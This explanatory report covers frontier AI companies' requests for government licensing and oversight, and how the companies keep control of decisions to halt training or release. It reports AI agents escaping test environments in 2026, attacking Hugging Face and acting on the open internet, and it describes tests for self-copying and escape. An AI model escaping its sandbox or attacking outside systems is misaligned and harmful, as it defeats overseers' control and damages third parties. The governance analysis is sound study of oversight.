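# Frontier AI companies' calls for government oversight and their control over decisions to halt

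## Who can order an AI company to stop

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, the heads of several of these companies have asked governments to license, test or otherwise oversee their most powerful models. During that time, the companies themselves have largely decided whether to stop training a model or keep it off the market.

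OpenAI has both called for government oversight and halted training itself. On 16 May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away, as quoted in Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. In the summer and autumn of 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models, after AI agents it was testing had broken out of closed test environments and acted on the open internet. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the second stop itself and set its own terms for ending it. It resumed training on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI did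 not report an order from any authority in either case.

### The parts of a halt decision

A halt decision is a decision to stop the training, internal use or release of an AI model on safety grounds. It has five parts, which different people can control: setting the trigger (the finding or event that should lead to a stop), judging whether the trigger has occurred, giving the order, enforcing it across staff and machines, and deciding when work may start again.

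OpenAI's own account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), shows that the company held all five in its first pause of 2026. One reason for the pause was that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another was early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy that lists dangerous abilities and sets the levels at which each requires more safeguards or a stop. For two weeks OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the models it meant to release next. Its staff then reviewed other suspended work piece by piece and decided what could resume. The largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. Under OpenAI's standing rule for day-to-day alarms, the teams on call should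 pause an activity if the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some of its training that summer.

A company that sets its own threshold for halting can also change it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on the day OpenAI explained its first pause, it announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. The new rules may well be stricter, and OpenAI also promised heavier monitoring and earlier safeguards, but the company would still be setting the limits for its own models.

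The power to permit a restart gets less attention than the power to order a stop. In September OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed the fix and done more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that some of those testers were the company's own models. Three weeks after the restart, two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, KSL reported. Those flaws may not have justified a longer stop, but METR and Redwood could only report them, and only OpenAI could decide what to do about them.

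The Preparedness Framework is an example of a safety framework, a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, early frameworks set conditions for halting both development and deployment if the developer's safeguards fall short. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. They found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. A voluntary framework can divide the five parts among a company's managers, board and advisers, but by itself it gives none of them to an outsider whom the company cannot overrule.

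### Development halts and deployment blocks

A development halt stops the training or internal use of a model before any release. A deployment block is an order or decision that keeps a finished model off the market or withdraws it. Either can happen without the other. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra but said it would eventually release the model, Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). A development halt does not have to stop training. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had suspended its staff's access to a model built for long tasks because the model failed in ways that the usual pre-release tests had not caught.

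Conversely, a company may keep using a model internally without ever releasing it to customers. OpenAI wrote its 2023 Preparedness Framework to cover both when to proceed with development and when to proceed with deployment. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz approved of the framework's separate thresholds for release and further training.

Blocking deployment and halting development guard against different harms. A deployment block keeps a dangerous tool away from customers who might misuse it, but it does not stop a model from causing damage from inside the laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so a law that covered only releases would not have applied to them. A development halt would also be harder for an authority to order, because anyone can see a product launch, but outsiders learn of a training run only if the company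 tells them or gives them access.

A development halt may also harm the company more. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked, according to Fortune (2026). Stopping internal use at such a company would slow research on every later model.

Witnesses at the 2023 hearing asked for different kinds of power. Gary Marcus, a professor and critic of the industry, wanted a safety review before any wide deployment and an agency with "authority to call things back", both of which are ways to block deployment (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) went further and suggested requirements for both the "development and release" of models above a threshold of capability.

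### Forms of oversight, from disclosure to licensing

The table ranks five forms of government oversight by how much of the decision to halt the release of a finished model they move outside the company.

| Form of oversight | Who judges the danger | Who can order a stop | What happens if no outsider acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The company | The company | The company may release |
| Outside testing | The company, with a second result beside its own | The company | The company may release |
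| Audit with a duty to report | The company and an auditor, who informs an authority | The company | The company may release |
| Court-ordered block | A judge | A judge | The company may release |
| Licensing | An authority | An authority | The model stays in |

Calder, an invented company, plans to release a new model on 1 June. Its safety framework forbids release if the model can break into well-defended test networks in at least half of its attempts. In staff tests, the model succeeded in 40% of attempts, but a few staff suspect that it would succeed more often with better tools.

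Under a disclosure law, Calder publishes its framework and a summary of its results. Outsiders can compare the two, but they cannot check the four-in-ten figure, and the model is still released on 1 June. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a real document of this kind, to meet a California law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers risks such as a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and to record why it accepts the risk of the models it does deploy. Those laws may give officials further powers, but under this document OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable.

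Suppose Calder must also hand the model to a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models or audits a company's safety practices. The evaluator equips the model with better tools and measures six in ten. This result is above the limit Calder set for itself, and it comes from people with no stake in the launch. Calder may postpone the release, or it may reply that no real attacker would have such tools and release the model on 1 June anyway.

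An auditor can examine the company's records as well as its model, while a tester sees only the model. Calder's auditor discovers that staff ran the test twice and dropped the worse result. If the auditor has a duty to report, it must tell an authority even if Calder objects. Calder still decides whether to release the model, unless the authority has the power to prevent it.

A court-ordered block gives somebody outside Calder, for the first time, the power to stop a release. The authority takes the auditor's findings to a judge and asks for an order blocking it, and Calder faces penalties if it defies the order. But the government has to bring the case and persuade the judge, and if that takes until July, customers will already have had the model for a month. Calder's own staff can also keep using the model unless the judge bars internal use too.

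Licensing reverses the default, because a company may not train or release a model without a permit that an authority can refuse or revoke. If the authority has doubts about Calder's four in ten, or is slow to decide, the model remains unreleased after 1 June. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham compared this to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without permission. When he proposed that an agency should be able to take away an AI company's licence, Altman answered, "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do." If training also required a licence, Calder would have needed one before it had a model to test, so the authority would have had to judge from the plan for the training run and from older models.

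The ranking is rough, because a licensing agency that never refuses anyone takes less control from a company than a determined court does. Labels can also mislead. In his written testimony, Altman asked the government to consider "licensing or registration", but a registration that no official can refuse is a form of disclosure.

Safety cases are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that they could serve either industry self-regulation or government regulation. The evidence might be identical in both, but a different body would have the power to reject it. Under the model Marcus proposed to the senators, as the law firm Pillsbury summarised it, developers would have to prove to a body like the US Food and Drug Administration,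 which approves medicines, that a program's benefits outweigh its harms. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Either a company's own managers or a government agency could impose such a requirement.

In the United States, the level of government matters too, because states such as California have passed their own AI laws. A federal law can preempt, or displace, state laws on the same subject. Replacing a state disclosure law with a federal licensing law would give companies less control over the decision to halt, while replacing it with a federal law that required little would give them more. A company's call for "federal rules" therefore can't be placed in the table without knowing what those rules would contain and which state laws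 they would displace.

### When asking for oversight and keeping the decision are consistent

A company can ask for government oversight and keep the decision to halt without contradicting itself. Disclosure, outside testing and audits all leave that decision with the company, so it can sincerely support them without giving up any power to halt. As long as no licensing authority exists, somebody has to decide when to stop, and a company that pauses its own training can still support having a regulator. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for voluntary slowdowns by companies and mandatory safety rules in the same blog post, Fortune reported.

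Competition can also reconcile the two positions. A company might fear that if it stopped alone, a less careful rival would take the lead. It could then refuse to make a unilateral commitment, which would apply whatever its competitors did, but offer a conditional commitment to stop if they did the same or the law made them. It could also ask for a law that stops everyone without contradicting itself.

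A company is inconsistent when it asks the government to take over part of the decision to halt and then resists handing over that part. If it has called for an agency that can refuse permits, and then fights a bill because the bill would create that power, it needs to explain why. So does a company that wants federal law to replace state law but opposes any enforceable federal law. Opposition to a single bill is weak evidence of inconsistency, since bills can be badly drafted. It is stronger evidence if the company proposes no alternative that would transfer the same part of the decision.

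In May 2025, Altman was one of four executives who urged senators to take a hands-off approach to AI. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described this as a notable shift in posture for some of them. This position is hard to reconcile with Altman's request for a licensing agency two years earlier, unless he had since changed his mind.

Four explanations could account for the distance between what the companies have asked for and what they have kept:

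- Strategic positioning: companies ask for oversight mainly to gain trust, shape the rules or burden rivals.
- The sequencing argument: a company should give up or use its power to halt only once its rivals are under the same obligation.
- Changed views: executives meant what they asked for, and later came to think differently about the risks or about regulation.
- Distrust of government: companies accept the case for outside control but do not trust the particular government that would exercise it.

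## 2023: Executives ask for licensing and lobby on its scope

Between May and July 2023, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic each proposed ways for a government to control the most powerful models. On the day of the Senate hearing in May, O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems* that there was no immediate sign Congress would write sweeping AI rules. European lawmakers were already writing theirs, so the companies had a draft to respond to in Brussels but not in Washington.

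### Altman's written and spoken requests

In his written testimony for the hearing, Altman wrote that the government "should consider" licensing or registration, alongside incentives for companies that complied fully. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), his opening statement used the weaker phrase "might consider" but made a stronger proposal, which combined licensing with testing and left out registration.

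Altman was firmer when senators questioned him. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which two or three rules they would make if the choice were theirs. Altman first chose an agency that could grant and remove licences. Second, he wanted safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's machines. A model would have to pass specific tests before deployment. Third, he wanted audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

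The written request could have been met with only a register, but the agency Altman described to Kennedy could have ordered a company to stop. Its licence would cover any "effort" above the threshold, so the agency could presumably have stopped training as well as release. Altman gave more detail about release, though later in the hearing he also spoke of standards that a model should meet before training.

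Although an answer to a hypothetical question is weaker evidence of a company's policy than a prepared text, Altman's answer was deliberate, since he also told Senator Lindsey Graham that OpenAI had "been calling for" licences.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked which systems such a law should cover. Altman said the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing power used to train a model, though it would need to come down as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought harder to define but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested models that could manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs, and models that could help create new biological agents. He wanted different rules for start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects working below the threshold.

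He also wanted to exempt existing models. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human abilities in all areas, and that this might take a long time. OpenAI could then have kept selling GPT-4, its most advanced model, without a licence. But his own examples made the exemption less secure. Earlier in the hearing he had told Senator Josh Hawley that these models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election a year away, so a strict regulator might have decided that GPT-4 already needed a licence.

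### OpenAI's international inspector

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They defined superintelligence as AI dramatically more capable than even AGI. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

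The founders modeled their proposal on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would come under an authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, restrict how widely a company deployed them, and set levels of security. The founders hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make this workable. Their list of powers was open-ended. As described, the authority could have limited or blocked a release, but its explicit powers over training were to inspect, audit and test, and did not include stopping a run.

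In the same post, the founders suggested that developers might agree, with the backing of such an organisation, to limit how fast the capability of the leading models grew each year. This would have affected training, since a company that reached the limit early would have had to wait. The founders did not say how to measure that growth, what the limit should be, or what would happen to a company that broke it. As an alternative, they suggested that major governments could set up a joint project and bring many existing efforts into it.

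The founders expected the authority to develop in stages. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting some of its likely requirements, and individual countries could then put them into law. Until a country did so, each company would still decide when to halt.

They also argued against trying to prevent superintelligence. The cost of building it was falling every year and more groups were trying, so they thought a ban would require something like global surveillance and might still fail. This is compatible with their hopes for tracking computing power, because inspectors would need to find only the largest projects, while enforcing a ban would require finding every project that might succeed.

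At the hearing, Altman had told Senator Dick Durbin that the United States could set international standards because of the chip supply chain and its power over the companies, which gave a reason to think that other countries would join. Critics doubted that the IAEA was a good model. Quartz pointed to the agency's mixed record in controlling the spread of nuclear technology, and a commentator for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued that the IAEA model had already failed. The IAEA also relies on its member states to act on what its inspectors find, so an AI agency built the same way would probably have needed national governments to enforce a halt.

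### Anthropic's pass mark

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, appeared before the same Senate subcommittee on 25 July. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, asked for a "testing and auditing regime" rather than licences. New models would have to pass safety tests during development and before release. Anthropic and six other companies had just promised the White House to do this kind of testing voluntarily. Amodei suggested that Congress could require it for all models and allow companies to deploy only those that pass.

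This would have worked much like a licence for releases, because a model that failed would not have been released. He also wanted tests at regular checkpoints during training so that developers could find and reduce dangers "before training progresses too far", but he did not say who could order a halt if a model failed one.

Amodei was also vague about enforcement. He proposed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as overseer, but this federal agency specialises in measurement and does not normally police companies, so another body would probably have had to keep a failed model off the market. According to a transcript of the hearing (Hendrix, 2023), he said that measurement and enforcement should work "in concert", and that the testers should include outside organisations and national security experts in government.

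Amodei was more open than Altman about the possible drawbacks of regulation. He wrote that rigorous standards might well cause a "substantial slowdown" in AI development, and that this might be necessary. He expected that within two to three years AI systems might be able to supply all the missing steps for a large-scale biological attack unless developers added safeguards. When Senator Peter Welch asked Altman in May about the dangers of creating an agency, Altman first named the risk of slowing American industry so much that China or another country moved faster.

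Amodei also worried about foreign competitors. He wrote that if the United States gave up the technology, it would hand the technology's power to adversaries. He therefore wanted to secure the supply of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and trained models, which would give the country "enough breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies. His position resembles the later sequencing argument, but he did not make the safety tests wait until rivals were under control.

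He acknowledged that the tests were a weak point. He wrote that it was hard to discover everything a model might do wrong without first releasing it widely, so a model could pass and still be dangerous. An authority with full power to block a release could therefore have lacked the evidence to use it. At the hearing he warned that without better measurement, regulation would become a "rubber stamp".

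### Microsoft's licences and Google's existing regulators

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by then, according to Perrigo's (2023) *TIME* investigation, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. On 25 May 2023 Microsoft published its own plan, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. The plan called for a new agency to license highly capable models, with rules for both development and deployment, and for separate licences for the data centres that run them. The agency could have stopped a release by refusing a licence, and could also have stopped training if Congress had required a licence before training began. Microsoft owns many large data centres and would probably have obtained a licence more easily than a small competitor.

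In comments to the US Commerce Department in June, Google proposed a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement instead of a single AI regulator, or "Department of AI". NIST would advise the agencies that already oversaw particular industries. A banking regulator might then stop banks from using a model for lending, and a health regulator might keep it out of hospitals, but nobody would have the general power to stop Google from training a model or releasing it to the public.

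IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, took a similar view at the May hearing. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself, and she told Graham she did not think a new agency was needed.

Google's 2023 position in Washington matched its position in Europe. Perrigo reported that Google and Microsoft had argued that the European Union's strictest duties should fall on companies that put AI to a risky use, not on those that build general-purpose systems. Microsoft's positions are harder to reconcile, because its American plan would have put the heaviest duties on the developers of the most capable models.

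### The letter asking for a six-month pause

While these proposals were about future rules, an open letter in March 2023 had asked for an immediate development halt. O'Brien described it as a response to the release of GPT-4 that month. Its signatories included the technology entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, and Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in May. When Hawley called the letter a moratorium on all further AI development, Marcus corrected him, saying that it covered only systems more advanced than GPT-4 and that about 27,000 people had signed it.

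Hawley asked Altman whether he would pause for six months. Altman replied that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it. He said the company was not training GPT-5 and did not plan to start in the next six months, but that "the frame of the letter is wrong". He said the important things were audits, red-teaming and safety standards, and asked what a company was supposed to do when the six months were over.

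That is a good objection, because a halt defined only by a date has no test for whether it is safe to resume. But it does not explain why OpenAI could not have promised to do what it already planned. By Altman's account, a six-month commitment not to train GPT-5 would have required little change to the company's plans. It would also have shown that OpenAI was willing to bind itself, but Altman preferred to keep the decision open.

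Altman expected that OpenAI would at some point find something it did not understand and would "really need to take a pause", though it had seen nothing of the kind yet. In this account, OpenAI would both find the problem and decide to stop. He gave no capability threshold that would trigger a halt. Companies tried to set such thresholds in their first frameworks later that year.

OpenAI faced little pressure at the hearing to go further and support a pause. Montgomery said she was not sure how practical a pause would be. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that the rest of the world would not stop, and Senator Cory Booker said that no enforcement body existed to impose a pause. Even Marcus, who had signed the letter calling for a pause, agreed that it was unrealistic. He said he had signed to draw attention to the problems and thought a moratorium should focus on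 deployment.

### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. Those it labels "high risk" face the strictest requirements, including transparency, traceability and human oversight. Perrigo used freedom of information requests to obtain European Commission documents showing how OpenAI had tried to narrow that category.

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they were worried that officials would treat general-purpose systems as high risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that the company did not say at that meeting what good regulation should look like. In September OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper with more specific requests:

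- Officials should not class general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as high risk in themselves, even though customers might put them to high-risk uses.
- Lawmakers should drop an amendment that would have labelled a system high risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. OpenAI thought a duty to label AI content was enough.
- Companies should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through what might be a long official assessment.
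- Some uses in education and employment should be exempt, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check, or writing job descriptions.

The version the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 was close to what OpenAI wanted. Lawmakers had removed earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high risk, left out the amendment OpenAI opposed, and added an exemption for systems that merely help people make decisions. They gave developers of "foundation models" (powerful general-purpose models) a shorter list of duties. These developers had to prevent illegal content, disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material, and carry out risk assessments.

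After reading the white paper, Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights said, "They got what they asked for." Her remark fairly describes the text, but it does not establish that OpenAI caused the changes, because Google and Microsoft had also been lobbying for similar changes. The text was not yet final law, as Parliament still had to negotiate the Act with the EU's other institutions.

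OpenAI replied that it had written the paper at the request of European policymakers, to explain how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and to comment on the draft Act as it then stood. A spokesperson said that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then, that OpenAI had spoken publicly about the technology's growing capabilities, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The company also told *TIME* it had supported creating a separate category for foundation models.

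The dates partly support this defence. OpenAI sent the white paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman testified, so the document does not show the company privately opposing what it was publicly requesting at the time. Its leaders may have become more worried in between. But OpenAI was still resisting the Act in May 2023, the month of the Senate hearing, when Altman told reporters in London that the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the warning and said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

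OpenAI's two positions do not directly contradict each other. Altman had told senators that licensing was not for existing products, and the high-risk label would have added duties to those products. OpenAI's founders also distinguished current systems from future ones in their post on superintelligence, where they compared the risks of current systems to those of other internet technologies. The two positions come closest to conflict over checks before release. Altman told Kennedy that models should pass tests before deployment, while OpenAI asked in the white paper to be free to make changes without prior official assessment, though only for updates made for safety.

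Still, these positions suited OpenAI. It asked for the strictest oversight of models that nobody had built, in a country with no bill to impose it, and for lighter duties on the products it was already selling, where a law was on its way. This behavior is consistent with strategic positioning, but also with an honest belief that the serious dangers lay with later models. Distinguishing the two explanations would require seeing how OpenAI reacted to a bill aimed at those later models.

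### The first charges of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the body meant to regulate it, or shapes the rules to its own advantage. At the May hearing, Marcus warned of an agency that appeared to be doing something while the cost of compliance kept small companies out. Hawley said federal agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they supervise, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Altman replied that he thought people could already sue, but he would welcome clearer laws.

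Blumenthal was more worried about expertise. He said Congress could create ten new agencies, but the companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientists. After the European documents came out, Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI's position amounted to "trust us to self-regulate". He said the company boasted about its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed making them the legal minimum.

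Altman mainly answered that the rules he wanted would fall on OpenAI itself. He told Welch that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and he warned against burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. When Booker raised the concentration of power in a few companies, Altman said it had dangers but also some benefits, because there would be fewer developers to watch closely.

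Some of Altman's critics believed he meant it. Marcus told the senators that Altman's sincerity was obvious to someone sitting next to him. Blumenthal also thought the witnesses' willingness to take part was genuine, although he had heard many industries support regulation and then oppose every specific rule.

Exempting small developers deals with only part of the capture problem, because a start-up would still need a licence at about the point where it began to compete with OpenAI. The exemption also does nothing about the shortage of expertise that worried Blumenthal. When Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. He also offered to send senators a list of dangerous capabilities to test for and, separately, suggestions for the thresholds. An agency that took its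 tests, thresholds and staff from the leading company might enforce its rules honestly and still order only halts that the company would have chosen itself.

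## 2023 to 2025: Companies write their own rules for stopping

In May 2023, Altman told senators that OpenAI would one day need to pause, but he named no ability or event that would make it do so. In September, Anthropic (2023) listed such triggers in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI published theirs in 2025. No law required any of these companies to write its first framework.

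### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic loosely based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but pose no real risk of catastrophe. It defined catastrophe as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a fixed list of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

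Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models whenever their abilities outgrew its safeguards. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts better training methods, and at least every three months. If a test gave a warning and the security required for the next safety level was not ready, training would stop while staff checked whether the alarm was false. Even after a false alarm, Anthropic had to write new tests and update the policy before it resumed training. The board of directors had to approve any update after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, so managers could not restart training alone. Anthropic also promised to arrange its finances so it could afford a pause.

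Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, shifted the judgment of danger from tests fixed in advance to employees. Staff had to argue in a report that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, would "make the ultimate determination", in the words of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2. They had to tell the board and the Trust about a decision to go ahead, but didn't need approval from either.

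Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. That is a fair objection to fixed tests, and the new procedure was stricter in one way, because if staff could not show that a model was below a threshold, Anthropic would treat it as above it. But the change moved the decision to restart from the directors to two managers.

Version 2.2 still had a firm rule for halting development. If a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would "pause training" until that security was in place. The rule for models already on sale was more flexible. The same two managers could approve temporary safeguards, and Anthropic would withdraw the model only if those failed, which it thought unlikely.

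The board kept the power to amend the policy. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. Anthropic argued that the dangers at this level did not justify guarding against such insiders. It may have been right, but it needed no outside approval to change the standard.

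Anthropic also judged its own compliance. Its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026), lists four ways it fell short during the first year. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic concluded that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It deserves credit for publishing the lapses, which outsiders probably would not have discovered. From version 2.0, it promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not of whether its decisions were safe.

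### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's 2023 framework graded models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing one only if it scored high or lower. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff made recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision.

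OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept this chain of command but changed which risks it covered. OpenAI now tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It dropped persuasion, although Altman had suggested to senators that manipulation should trigger licensing. OpenAI said persuasion needed solutions across society and did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which starts when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or when economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. It said it would address persuasion through its usage rules instead.

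Under the revised framework, a model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Such a model also needs working safeguards during development, but in 2025 OpenAI had not yet written the standard for them. OpenAI would therefore decide both when to halt and what would end the halt. It said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold, and it announced that update in August 2026.

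OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has little independence. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The chief executive is also responsible for "accepting any residual risks". Outside experts test a model or its safeguards only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process.

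Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined which actions the framework allows, refuses, demands, encourages or discourages. They concluded that it guarantees no practice for reducing risk. This is plausible even though the framework contains the words "halt further development", because the chief executive can accept remaining risk and so treat a requirement as satisfied.

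### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea held an AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A few others joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

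This promise covers both developing and deploying models, and it has no exception for companies whose rivals are less careful. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government where it thinks this appropriate, and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. The commitments are voluntary, and they created no body to check compliance and no penalty for breaking them. A company could also raise a threshold it found inconvenient without breaking its promise.

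The commitments led more companies to write frameworks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report* that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) named six companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that had promised a framework but not published one, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI. Two other leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had neither signed the commitments nor published frameworks.

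### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, named three internal councils that might review a model. Version 3.0, seven months later, replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", so a reader can no longer tell who would order a stop. Stelling and colleagues list other details lost between the two versions. Version 2.0 had a threshold for AI that might, for example, double the pace of AI progress compared with 2020 to 2024, while version 3.0 mentions only "historical rates". However, Google DeepMind covered more kinds of danger than any other company in their study, including harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped.

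Meta starts from catastrophes it wants to prevent, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company, and works out how an attacker might cause them. It commits to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" such an attack if it cannot reduce the risk enough. A group of senior leaders makes that decision. Meta describes these catastrophes more specifically than most companies do, and Stelling and colleagues gave it their highest mark for describing the harms that a company will not accept.

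xAI commits itself to the least. If it judges a risk "material and unjustifiable", it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". In a draft from February 2025 it had set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July it released Grok 4, a model that exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack, and in August it published a final version without those thresholds. xAI may have had a technical reason for removing them, but it did not explain the change. It also weakened a promise to notify law enforcement immediately, so that it now only "may" do so.

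### Who holds each power

The table compares the five companies' frameworks from 2023 to the end of 2025. Each company sets its own thresholds, and no outsider can veto its decisions.

| Framework | Who judges whether a model has crossed a threshold | Who can stop training or release | Who can overrule that decision | Who can amend the policy | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (2023) | Staff, using tests fixed in advance | Management | The board, which must approve the policy update needed to restart | The board | The Trust advises on changes |
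| Anthropic, version 2 (2024–25) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people | Nobody named; the board and Trust see the decision | The board | The Trust advises on changes; a reviewer checks procedure |
| OpenAI (2023 and 2025) | Chief executive or delegate, on staff advice | Chief executive or delegate | The board | Chief executive or delegate, subject to the board | Experts test models if OpenAI asks |
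| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | An unnamed internal body | An unnamed internal body | Nobody named | Unnamed internal bodies | Experts may advise |
| Meta | Senior leaders | Senior leaders | Nobody named | Meta, by no stated procedure | Experts may advise |
| xAI | Nobody clearly named | Nobody clearly named | Nobody named | xAI, by no stated procedure | Testers and agencies may see documents |

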